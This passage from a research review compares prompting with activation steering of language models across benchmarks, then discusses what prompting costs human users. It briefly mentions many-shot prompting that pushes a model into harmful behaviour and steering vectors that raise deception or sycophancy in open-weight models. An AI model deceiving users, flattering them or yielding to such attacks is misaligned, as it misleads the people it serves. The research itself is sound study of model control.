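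Steering can also be sensitive to the prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that vectors often carried over to new prompts, but for several concepts they stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

The example texts can also differ in ways the engineer didn't intend. Suppose the second number in the activations reflects how much a text is about history, and most of her correcting replies are about history. The averages might then be (4, 5) and (1, 2), which gives the vector (3, 3), and steering would push every conversation toward history. Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. A vector made only from averages scored 0.306, down from 0.565. Their method, CCS, keeps only the parts of the vector along which the target examples vary more than examples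 of other concepts do. It scored 0.543 on the same unbalanced data, 12% below its result with balanced topics.

### Steering through a long conversation

Instructions can fade over a long conversation, but steering acts on each new token, so its effect might hold steady. Xenos and colleagues tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, using five concepts. The table gives the percentage of replies that were both fluent and on the concept.

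| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 36 | 10 |
| Linear-AcT, which adjusts several layers | 52 | 37 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| CCS | 93 | 80 |

The methods failed in different ways. With a system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept. With CCS, the replies lost fluency, but almost all of them kept the concept, and more did so at the end of the conversation than at the beginning. With CAA, the model got stuck in loops of repeated text. The likely reason is that steered replies stay in the context window, where the model continues their patterns while steering pushes each new token further in the same direction. The researchers chose each steering method's settings on the first turn, so some settings may have been too strong for later turns.

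Training on longer texts can reduce the drift. The overall score of the trained steering method in *DIAL* (2026) fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. After its developers added earlier conversation turns to half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns. They gave the same training to a fine-tuned model that takes its concept from a line in the prompt. When that line appeared only in the first message, the model had lost the concept by the second turn and scored 0.12 by the tenth.

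### A prompt as a change to the activations

An instruction in the prompt changes activations too, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured how. They had a model write a reply with an instruction, for example one that asks it to flatter the user. Then they ran the same reply through the model again without the instruction. The difference at each token $i$ is the instruction's contribution:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

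Written this way, any prompt is by definition a form of activation steering, with a different vector at every token. The experiment measured the size of these changes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction to flatter had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. The strongest effects came at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn either flattering or neutral. CAA, by contrast, adds the same vector at every token.

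Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that varies in the same way. They call it a prompt steering replacement, or PSR. It uses one direction $z$ per layer and calculates from each activation how much of it to add:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b)$$

With $z = (3, 0)$, $w = (0, 1)$, $b = -2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the activation (1, 1) gives $\lambda = 0$ and stays as it is. The activation (1, 3) gives $\lambda = 1$ and becomes (4, 3).

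To train a PSR for a trait, 1,000 replies were sampled from the model with instructions that asked for the trait, and those that were incoherent or didn't show it were discarded. Training then adjusted $z$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. A variant instead adjusted them to make the prompted replies as probable as possible.

The first test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so the table compares the methods at the same level of coherence that prompting achieved. The scores run from 0 to 100 and show how strongly each trait appeared.

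| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR in every layer beat prompting on all three models, though by only about one point on the two Llama models. Varying the strength from token to token helped most with single-layer steering. With steering in every layer, trained constant vectors did about as well. The model's later layers seem to correct some of the mismatch between steered and prompted activations. Right after single-layer steering, the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering, but they moved closer in later layers.

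Prompting did better than PSR on formatting instructions from the benchmark IFEval, such as a request for a certain number of sections. On Gemma 2 9B, the best PSR variant followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting, and the best variant was slightly behind prompting on two of the three other models. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail such as the number of sections, and a vector trained for "several sections" can't specify three. Without those five, PSR in every layer beat prompting on three of the four models.

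Combining a prompt with single-layer PSR worked better than prompting alone. It raised the four models' scores to between 83.2% and 93.1%, though coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points. On AxBench, PSR in every layer scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. It led by more on the 2B model, 0.871 to 0.731, but its answers were less relevant.

PSR learns from a prompt that already works, so it can't help an engineer who hasn't found one. It could outperform that prompt partly because its training data exclude cases where the prompt failed. For an engineer who has a working prompt, the main gains would be a shorter prompt and control over how strongly the steering affects the model.

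### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting to steering. They propose that examples add evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior odds. If $P$ is the probability that the model behaves in the target way after $N$ examples, then

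$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = k\alpha + b + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

The constant $b$ gives the log odds with no examples and no steering, $k$ is the effect of one unit of the steering factor, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the examples. The exponent is less than 1, so each further example adds less. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target behavior becomes the more likely one:

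$$N^* = \left[-\frac{k\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

The numbers in the next table are illustrative, with $b = -4$, $k = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

| Examples | Steering factor | Log odds | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Four examples raise the probability by 10 percentage points, and so does steering with a factor of 1. Together they raise it by 48 points, because their effects add in log odds, not probability. The model would need 16 examples to reach 50% without steering and 36 with a factor of −1. A small change in the number of examples or the steering factor can therefore have a sudden effect near the crossover point. This matters for safety because attackers can fill a long prompt with examples of a harmful behavior until the model adopts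 it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked whether it would say various statements. They fitted the formula's constants for each of five personas. For steering factors left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual ones at 0.98. The predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97.

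The formula stops fitting at very large steering factors, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many questions. It treats steering as the same push for every input, whereas Braun and colleagues found that the push often goes the wrong way on single questions. These findings are compatible because shifts that differ between questions can still have a regular average. The word "prior" is partly a choice of description. Any constant added to the log odds could equally count as extra evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues call it a prior because it doesn't depend on the input.

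### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt is fixed before the reply begins, while steering usually continues until the reply ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could also stop early. They began with a single attention head, which gives a token added to the end of a prompt some attention weight and mixes in its value. They proved that steering can produce the same output by changing the internal state of the token that was already last, so that it has the combined effect of both tokens.

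Suppose that, before the attention head scales its weights to add up to 1, the last token has weight 2 and value (1, 0), and the added token would have weight 6 and value (0, 1). If steering changes the existing token's weight to 8 and its value to (0.25, 0.75), the head's output is the same as with both tokens. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a steering vector exists under a fairly mild condition on the head's weight matrices. But they hold the other activations fixed, and the vector depends on which position is reading the context. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch between steering and prompting tended to grow as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions. The proof therefore connects the two methods at one step of the computation but doesn't show that they are equivalent over a whole reply.

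Zhu and Zhu applied ordinary steering directions to either the last token of the prompt or a span of five tokens starting there. They tested four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats for math problems. These short interventions often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, and they reduced accuracy less on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In one example, a user asked how to synthesize a dangerous opioid. After they steered a single token, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and refused.

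A short intervention usually needs a larger factor. If steering with factor $\lambda$ covers the positions in a set $S$, and $a_i$ is the attention weight of position $i$, the matching factor for steering position $j$ alone is approximately

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If four positions have attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, steering only the last one with a factor of 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 1.25 gives the same attention output as steering all four with a factor of 0.5. The factor that matches the output isn't necessarily the best one for the behavior, so Zhu and Zhu still chose their factors by testing.

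The method that gave more control depended on the task. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the answer as plain text. The models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, which may explain the difference between the two formats, since a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

The refusal might last only because the model continues from the word "Sorry". The math problems suggest that more than this can carry over, since steering at the start still affected how the model wrote its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. We can't tell from Zhu and Zhu's experiments whether the effect persists in the altered activations or in the text the model has written since. The experiments also didn't test whether one steered token would still make an assistant correct its user twenty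 messages later.

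## Prompting and internal-state steering measured side by side

Steering beat prompting in some of the tests described so far and lost in others, but those tests used different models, tasks and metrics. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks that run many methods on the same models with the same questions. The results matter most to engineers who have access to a model's activations and are deciding whether to use them.

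### How the comparisons score a reply

Suppose an engineer steers a model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, and a user asks for a pasta recipe. A reply that talks only about the bridge expresses the concept but is useless to the user. Several comparisons therefore use a judge model to rate each reply on three things: how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the user's instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). They combine the ratings with a harmonic mean:

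$$O = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. The replies in the table are illustrative, with ratings from 0 to 2.

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
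| A clumsy text full of the bridge, with a little pasta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| A fluent text about the bridge alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

Strong steering that harms the answer (2, 1, 1) therefore scores lower than a weaker effect that leaves the answer intact (1, 2, 2). With an ordinary average, the clumsy text would have scored no higher than the recipe that ignores the concept.

The instruction rating usually measures only whether the reply is on topic. A recipe with an hour's boiling time can still get full marks.

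### AxBench and the reply to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It had four tasks, one for each of two layers in each model, and each task used 500 concepts from lists of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept came with 144 example texts, half of which expressed it. The researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept, using five to choose among 14 steering factors and the other five to score the result. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

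The table averages over the two layers of each model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
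| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting's clear lead comes from the 9B model, which follows instructions better than the 2B model. Better instruction-following helps a prompt a lot but gives a steering vector no obvious advantage. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT tied. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, while later researchers count it as steering, so whether prompting beat all steering methods on the 2B model depends partly on how LoReFT is classified.

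Later methods did better, including Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR, which narrowly beat prompting on the same benchmark when it steered every layer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. A program had written the labels, and a feature labeled "baseball" may do little to make a model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag if it was active in most posts with the tag and few without it. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately.

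On Gemma 2 9B, features matched to several of the sites' topics scored roughly 0.6, about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. A random sample of 100 features with the original labels scored close to the original results, so choosing and labeling features better seems to explain most of the gain.

Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so it stayed ahead of steering. Feature steering also starts from features that happen to have a clear label, and there may be no clean feature for the behavior an engineer wants, such as correcting users. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call the technique "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

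### Broad traits and exact words

Prompting and internal-state steering differ most when a person wants a particular phrase rather than a general trait. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, which measures control over personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of detail. For personality, the broad target might be autonomy. At the next level, the model must express autonomy through self-directed choice, and at the most specific level it must use the word "self-authored".

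The table gives harmonic means for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three areas. The ratings here run from 0 to 4. RePS is the steering method trained on preferences.

| Target | No steering | Prompt | Difference between averages | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| How to express it | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
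| Average | 0.81 | 3.10 | 1.98 | 2.56 |

On broad targets, steering did as well as a plain instruction. Steered replies expressed the concept more strongly, but they followed the user's instruction less well or were less fluent. Adding three examples to the prompt made no real difference on broad targets with Gemma, but it put prompting ahead of steering on the other two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt with examples scored 3.33 and steering with RePS scored 2.87.

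When the target was exact wording, steering with a difference between average internal states did hardly better than no steering. One likely reason is that the required word takes up only a few tokens of each example, so a vector averaged over all the tokens would contain little trace of it. A prompt puts the word in the context, where attention heads can copy it.

Timing is another problem, because a constant vector pushes the same way at every token. Suppose steering gives the word an independent 1% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions. It then appears in only 63% of replies. Raising the chance to 3% gets it into 95% of replies, but 80% of all replies then contain it more than once. A prompted model can attend to both the request and its own reply so far, so it can use the word once and stop. Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors had a similar difficulty with instructions to write a specific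 number of sections.

RePS scored 1.92, so training a vector toward the required replies solves part of the problem. Increasing the steering strength often doesn't help. Xu and colleagues found that the concept rating for exact wording could stay low even when steering was strong enough to harm the rest of the reply.

The engineer's instruction "Point out the user's mistakes" describes a broad behavior, so steering might suit it. If her product requires every correction to begin with "One correction:", she should put that requirement in the prompt.

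### SteerScope's wider count of side effects

A fluent, on-topic reply can still be wrong or harmful, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures much more than AxBench did. Its benchmark, SteerScope, uses 15 metrics to compare 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods are 19 forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

| Group | Metrics |
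|---|---|
| Efficacy | How clearly replies express the concept |
| Language and instructions | Fluency, relevance to the instruction, precise instructions (IFEval) |
| Ability | Knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH), language understanding (SuperGLUE) |
| Safety and truthfulness | Two measures of social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones |
| Robustness | Effect in other languages, effect with less training data, variation between training samples |

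Eleven of these metrics measure side effects. After reversing the scales on which lower is better, Yang and colleagues averaged the losses:

$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{without}}-x_j^{\text{with}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ with or without the method, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 2, its loss is 0.1. $S = 0.12$ means the metrics fell by an average of 12% of their range.

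On both models and at every steering strength tested, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers every layer, had the strongest effect of any steering method in the language comparison below. Across the whole benchmark, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

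The trade-off is clearest in replies to English instructions about text concepts. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 points and prompting raised it by 1.08, but relevance fell by 0.20 points with A-PSR and only 0.04 with prompting. A-PSR still had the larger gain in the harmonic mean, 1.18 against 1.03, which is why it looks better than prompting on an AxBench-style test.

In SteerScope, A-PSR has a stronger effect than prompting but causes more side effects. An engineer who needs the stronger effect could reasonably accept them, so the results don't show that prompting is better in every respect. But she can't turn a steering method down to just above the prompt's level and expect fewer side effects than the prompt causes.

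The average gives a loss of fluency the same weight as an equal rise in social bias, and few people would choose those weights. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When they drew weights that mostly favored a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a small chance of finding a better method.

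Methods that train the intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from examples or take it from a sparse autoencoder. Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated score, such as MMLU accuracy on the 2B model. Steering in the opposite direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains seem to come from overlap between the concept and the ability rather than from any small disturbance.

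Yang and colleagues also built the interventions with their usual training data and tested them on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the gain in the harmonic mean in English and the average share of that gain that remained in the other four languages.

| Method | English gain, 2B | Share kept, 2B | English gain, 9B | Share kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
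| Prompt written by a model | 0.84 | 100% | 1.03 | 95% |
| One fixed sentence as a prompt | 0.60 | 98% | 0.98 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 92% | 1.18 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 92% | 0.69 | 94% |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 79% | 0.92 | 80% |
| RePS | 0.63 | 57% | 0.88 | 76% |
| Difference between averages | 0.22 | 46% | 0.35 | 88% |

Most steering methods kept a smaller share of their gain than prompting did, but A-PSR kept a slightly larger share on the 9B model. This share can be misleading when the gain is small. For example, a vector from a linear classifier kept 123% of its gain on the 9B model, but its English gain was only 0.21.

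The losses came mainly from the quality of the replies. With RePS on the 2B model, steering raised concept expression by about 0.9 points both in English and in the other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.48 points in English and 0.82 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.17 and 0.43. A team that checks only whether the trait still appears in Korean would miss the drop in quality.

### Personality traits and public figures

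In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether some behaviors suit steering better than others. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with those from a simple prompt, "You are" followed by a description. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
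| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts. The name "Marie Curie" in a prompt lets the model retrieve related facts about radium and Paris, while a vector built from a few example prompts may capture only her manner. The study steered only one layer, though, and another might have worked better for public figures.

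The scores in the table measure only the behavior. Over all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies averaged around 80 and 88. If the trials include steering factors nobody would choose, steering would reduce quality less at a sensible setting. Even so, its leads of two or three points on personality and misalignment might well disappear if the scores also included reply quality.

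Sycophancy was one of the behaviors that steering increased most. This is a risk with open-weight models, since anyone who can run one can add a vector that makes it more sycophantic. The result is also mildly encouraging for the engineer, because it suggests that the model represents sycophancy in a way a vector can change. But she wants to reduce sycophancy, and steering may not reduce it as well as it increases it.

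### Graded strength

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with steering vectors on emotions such as anger and joy. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "intensely" to set the strength. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at two strengths. The second column gives the percentage of open-ended replies in which a judge model recognized the intended emotion.

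| Method | Intended emotion (%) | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, medium to high intensity | 74.6 to 77.5 | 4.9 to 4.8 | 4.6 to 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, medium to high | 84.6 to 87.3 | 4.7 to 4.6 | 4.4 to 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers, factor 3 to 5 | 50.3 to 74.5 | 4.8 to 4.3 | 4.6 to 3.9 |
| Vector in every layer, factor 0.55 to 0.80 | 72.7 to 92.4 | 4.5 to 2.4 | 4.0 to 1.7 |
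| Fine-tuning | 73.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues rank prompting first, especially with examples. Vectors and fine-tuning were often about as effective as a plain instruction. Applying the vector in every layer produced the highest percentage, but the text was so broken that they treat it as a failure of the method, and they exclude settings with fluency below 4.

Vectors did offer finer control. The share of outputs with a recognizable emotion changed by about 3 percentage points when the intensity word changed, and by 24 when the vector's factor changed from 3 to 5. Recognizability isn't quite the same as intensity, though, and the researchers found that words such as "slightly" reliably changed the perceived tone.

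The steering factor is useful only within a limited range. Bas and Novak found that the behavior was usually strongest at low to moderate factors and weakened at higher ones, while relevance and coherence kept falling. In SteerEval, the harmonic mean also peaked at moderate strength.

### Using both at once

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested prompts, steering vectors and combinations of the two as ways to change the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty or toxicity of summaries. The tests covered summaries of conversations, news and scientific articles, written by 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The results were scored mainly with text classifiers and similar tools instead of a general-purpose judge model, so the study is a useful check on the others.

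On Llama 1B, the average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for an optimistic summary. Steering with the neutral prompt gave 0.20 at a factor of 1 and 0.79 at a factor of 2. Steering had stronger effects than prompting on the small models and about equal effects on the larger ones. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. With steering factors above 2, models first invented facts to fit the requested tone and then repeated the same words.

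Combining prompting with steering worked best at moderate strength. Steering alone needed a factor of about 1.5 to move the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about 0.5, while steering with a matching prompt needed a factor of 0.5. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which the effects of examples and steering add in log odds, though they tested it with example answers rather than instructions.

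*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks sparse autoencoder features to match a plain-language request and sets their strength automatically. Llama 8B and 70B answered 171 MMLU questions while following 14 requests, such as to be humorous or diplomatic. Judge models scored each answer's behavior and coherence, with 5 as the best score.

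| Method | Behavior, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behavior, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Combining the methods produced the strongest behavior on the 8B model, but on the 70B model the behavior was weaker than with Auto Steer alone. The combination was less accurate than prompting on both models. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that were counted as wrong because they didn't use the required format.

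Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance. But their prompts barely changed the behavior, especially on the larger model, so they had little chance to do damage. A fairer test would compare a stronger prompt with weaker steering. The summary study comes closer to this because it tested many steering factors. Its best results came at moderate factors, which Auto Steer's single automatic setting may have overshot.

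### The engineer's effort

The main costs of each method are roughly these:

| | Prompt | Vector from averages | Trained steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts | None required | Usually tens to hundreds | 144 per concept in the benchmarks | 72 with the concept in the benchmarks |
| What to tune | Wording | Layer and factor | Layer, factor and training settings | Training settings |
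| Access | Any model | Activations | Activations and gradients | Weights or a paid training service |
| Extra cost per reply | The prompt's tokens | Almost none | Small | Almost none |

Every method also needs test messages, but tuning the steering factor requires many more replies and ratings. In AxBench's procedure, testing 14 factors on ten instructions takes 140 replies and 420 ratings per concept, while testing a single prompt takes 10 replies and 30 ratings. The right range of factors also differs between methods. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.04 for one method to 1,100 for another.

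An engineer can't easily skip this testing. Bas and Novak looked for a link between how well a steering vector worked and how far apart its two kinds of example were, but across 50 behaviors the correlation was practically zero (−0.05). Earlier work had more success with how consistently the examples differed, which may be a better guide than how much they differed.

Which method works better can depend on the amount of training data. With 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the harmonic mean on Gemma 2 9B by 0.91 and LoRA raised it by only 0.09, while the prompt raised it by 1.06. With 144 examples, A-PSR raised it more than the prompt did, as in the language comparison. A simple difference between averages kept more of its effect when data were scarce, but its effect was smaller to begin with.

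Yang and colleagues don't report how much compute each method takes, but it can be roughly estimated. A model with 9 billion weights does about 9 billion multiplications per token. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes a few thousand additions, which is negligible by comparison. A 100-token instruction gives the model 100 more tokens to process on every call, though the software can store the instruction's keys and values and reuse them.

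The larger drawback of steering is that the engineer usually has to run the model herself. If she now pays for a closed model, she would have to switch to an open-weight one, set up the hardware and probably accept a less capable assistant. The scores above don't include that loss of capability, because each study compares methods on the same model.

### Which models, judges and prompts the results cover

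The largest model in these studies has 70 billion weights, and AxBench and SteerScope use none larger than 9 billion. In AxBench and the summary study, prompting improved more than steering did with a larger model. Its advantage over steering could therefore be greater in the best commercial models, but outside researchers can't test this because they can't steer those models.

The judge models are also far from perfect. In AxBench's check, five people each rated 30 replies. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the people themselves, who agreed only moderately. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the requested topic but still got a concept rating of 0.

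The tasks in AxBench and SteerScope also differ from the engineer's because the model must bring up a concept even when it has nothing to do with the question. A strong effect therefore almost has to make the reply less relevant. Pointing out a mistake in the user's message is usually relevant, so steering toward it might do less harm than these benchmarks suggest, though she would have to check whether the model invents objections.

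The winning prompts were usually written by another language model. GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts for AxBench's concepts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote SteerScope's, sometimes including examples. SteerScope also tested a fixed one-sentence instruction to include content related to the concept, which is closer to what a busy person might type. It did almost as well as the longer prompt on the 9B model, but on the 2B model it gained 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the longer prompt, and fell behind A-PSR, LoReFT, LoRA and even RePS.

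These results don't show that casual human prompts beat steering. If the engineer's one-line instruction works less well than a steering vector on her own test messages, she should have a model write a fuller prompt and repeat the comparison before taking on the work of steering.

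## What prompting costs the people who work with a model

In the comparisons of prompting with steering, every method had a fixed target, and another language model often wrote the prompt. Someone using a chatbot usually has neither advantage. Suppose a user asks for an email telling his landlord that the heating has failed again, and the draft sounds wrong. He has to work out what he wants, put it into words, judge the new draft and often revise it again.

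### Knowing what one wants

The best-known studies of these difficulties date from 2023 and 2024, so they describe people working with much weaker models than today's. Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) called one difficulty the "gulf of envisioning", because users have to imagine what a model could produce before they can ask for it. They may not know whether the model can do the task, how to instruct it, or how to tell whether the answer meets their goal. Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) described the burden as metacognitive, because people have to monitor their own thinking. Like managers delegating work, users must know their goal, divide the task into parts and decide how far to trust their own assessment of the result.

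A user may discover that they wanted a firmer email only when they see one. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) cites Paul Slovic's argument that people often form preferences from the options in front of them instead of recalling preferences they already had. In a chat window, users have to write the instruction before they see any options.

A better model can more often guess what people usually want, but it can't infer a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. Anthropic reports a similar limit in its analysis of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. People decide what to build, and the agent decides how. Users who know the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from misunderstandings, while coding skill matters less. The analysis is based on ordinary use, so users who know the subject may also have given the agent different tasks.

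### Putting it into words

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people without AI training try to improve a recipe chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The participants worked by trial and error, generalized from very few conversations, and expected the model to take instructions as a person would. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), Morris argued that prompting is a poor interface for the general public and that developers should replace it.

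Part of this problem has shrunk because current models follow plain requests far better than the version of GPT-3 behind the recipe chatbot. Users now lose little by not knowing tricks such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. But they still have to describe what they want, and a better model can make a good description more valuable.

Jahani and colleagues (2024) showed this with image generators in *As Generative Models Improve, People Must Adapt Their Prompts*. They gave about 1,900 people a picture and ten attempts to recreate it by writing prompts. Some worked with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others with the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. The DALL-E 3 group got closer to the target, but its members also wrote longer and more descriptive prompts. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran prompts written for one model on the other. If $S_m(p)$ is the similarity to the target when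 model $m$ receives prompts $p$, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts from the two groups, the gain splits into two parts:

$$S_3(p_3)-S_2(p_2)=\underbrace{S_3(p_2)-S_2(p_2)}_{\text{better model, old prompts}}+\underbrace{S_3(p_3)-S_3(p_2)}_{\text{changed prompts}}$$

Each part made up about half of the gain. In a third group, a language model rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, and this group lost more than half of the advantage over DALL-E 2. One plausible reason is that the language model, without the target picture to work from, added details that weren't in it.

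Everyone in this experiment could see the target, so they knew exactly what they wanted and, unlike the man writing to his landlord, could judge each attempt at a glance. The models are also several years old. Still, the result suggests that people who get a better model but keep their old habits can miss part of the improvement, as developers can when they keep an old prompt.

For text, the recent evidence is less direct. In Mallavarapu and Gu's 2026 study, 16 people revised short texts by prompting and rated the effort at a median of 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. All of them had experience with writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day, so practice hadn't made the work feel easy. But the model had only 4 billion weights, and nobody in the study tried a leading commercial model, which people might find less tiring.

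### Judging the answer

A model can write in seconds what takes a person an hour to check. In a study reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but they were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often divided the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. Either way, a company that judged people only by how much they finished would have ranked some of the invalid solutions above the careful ones.

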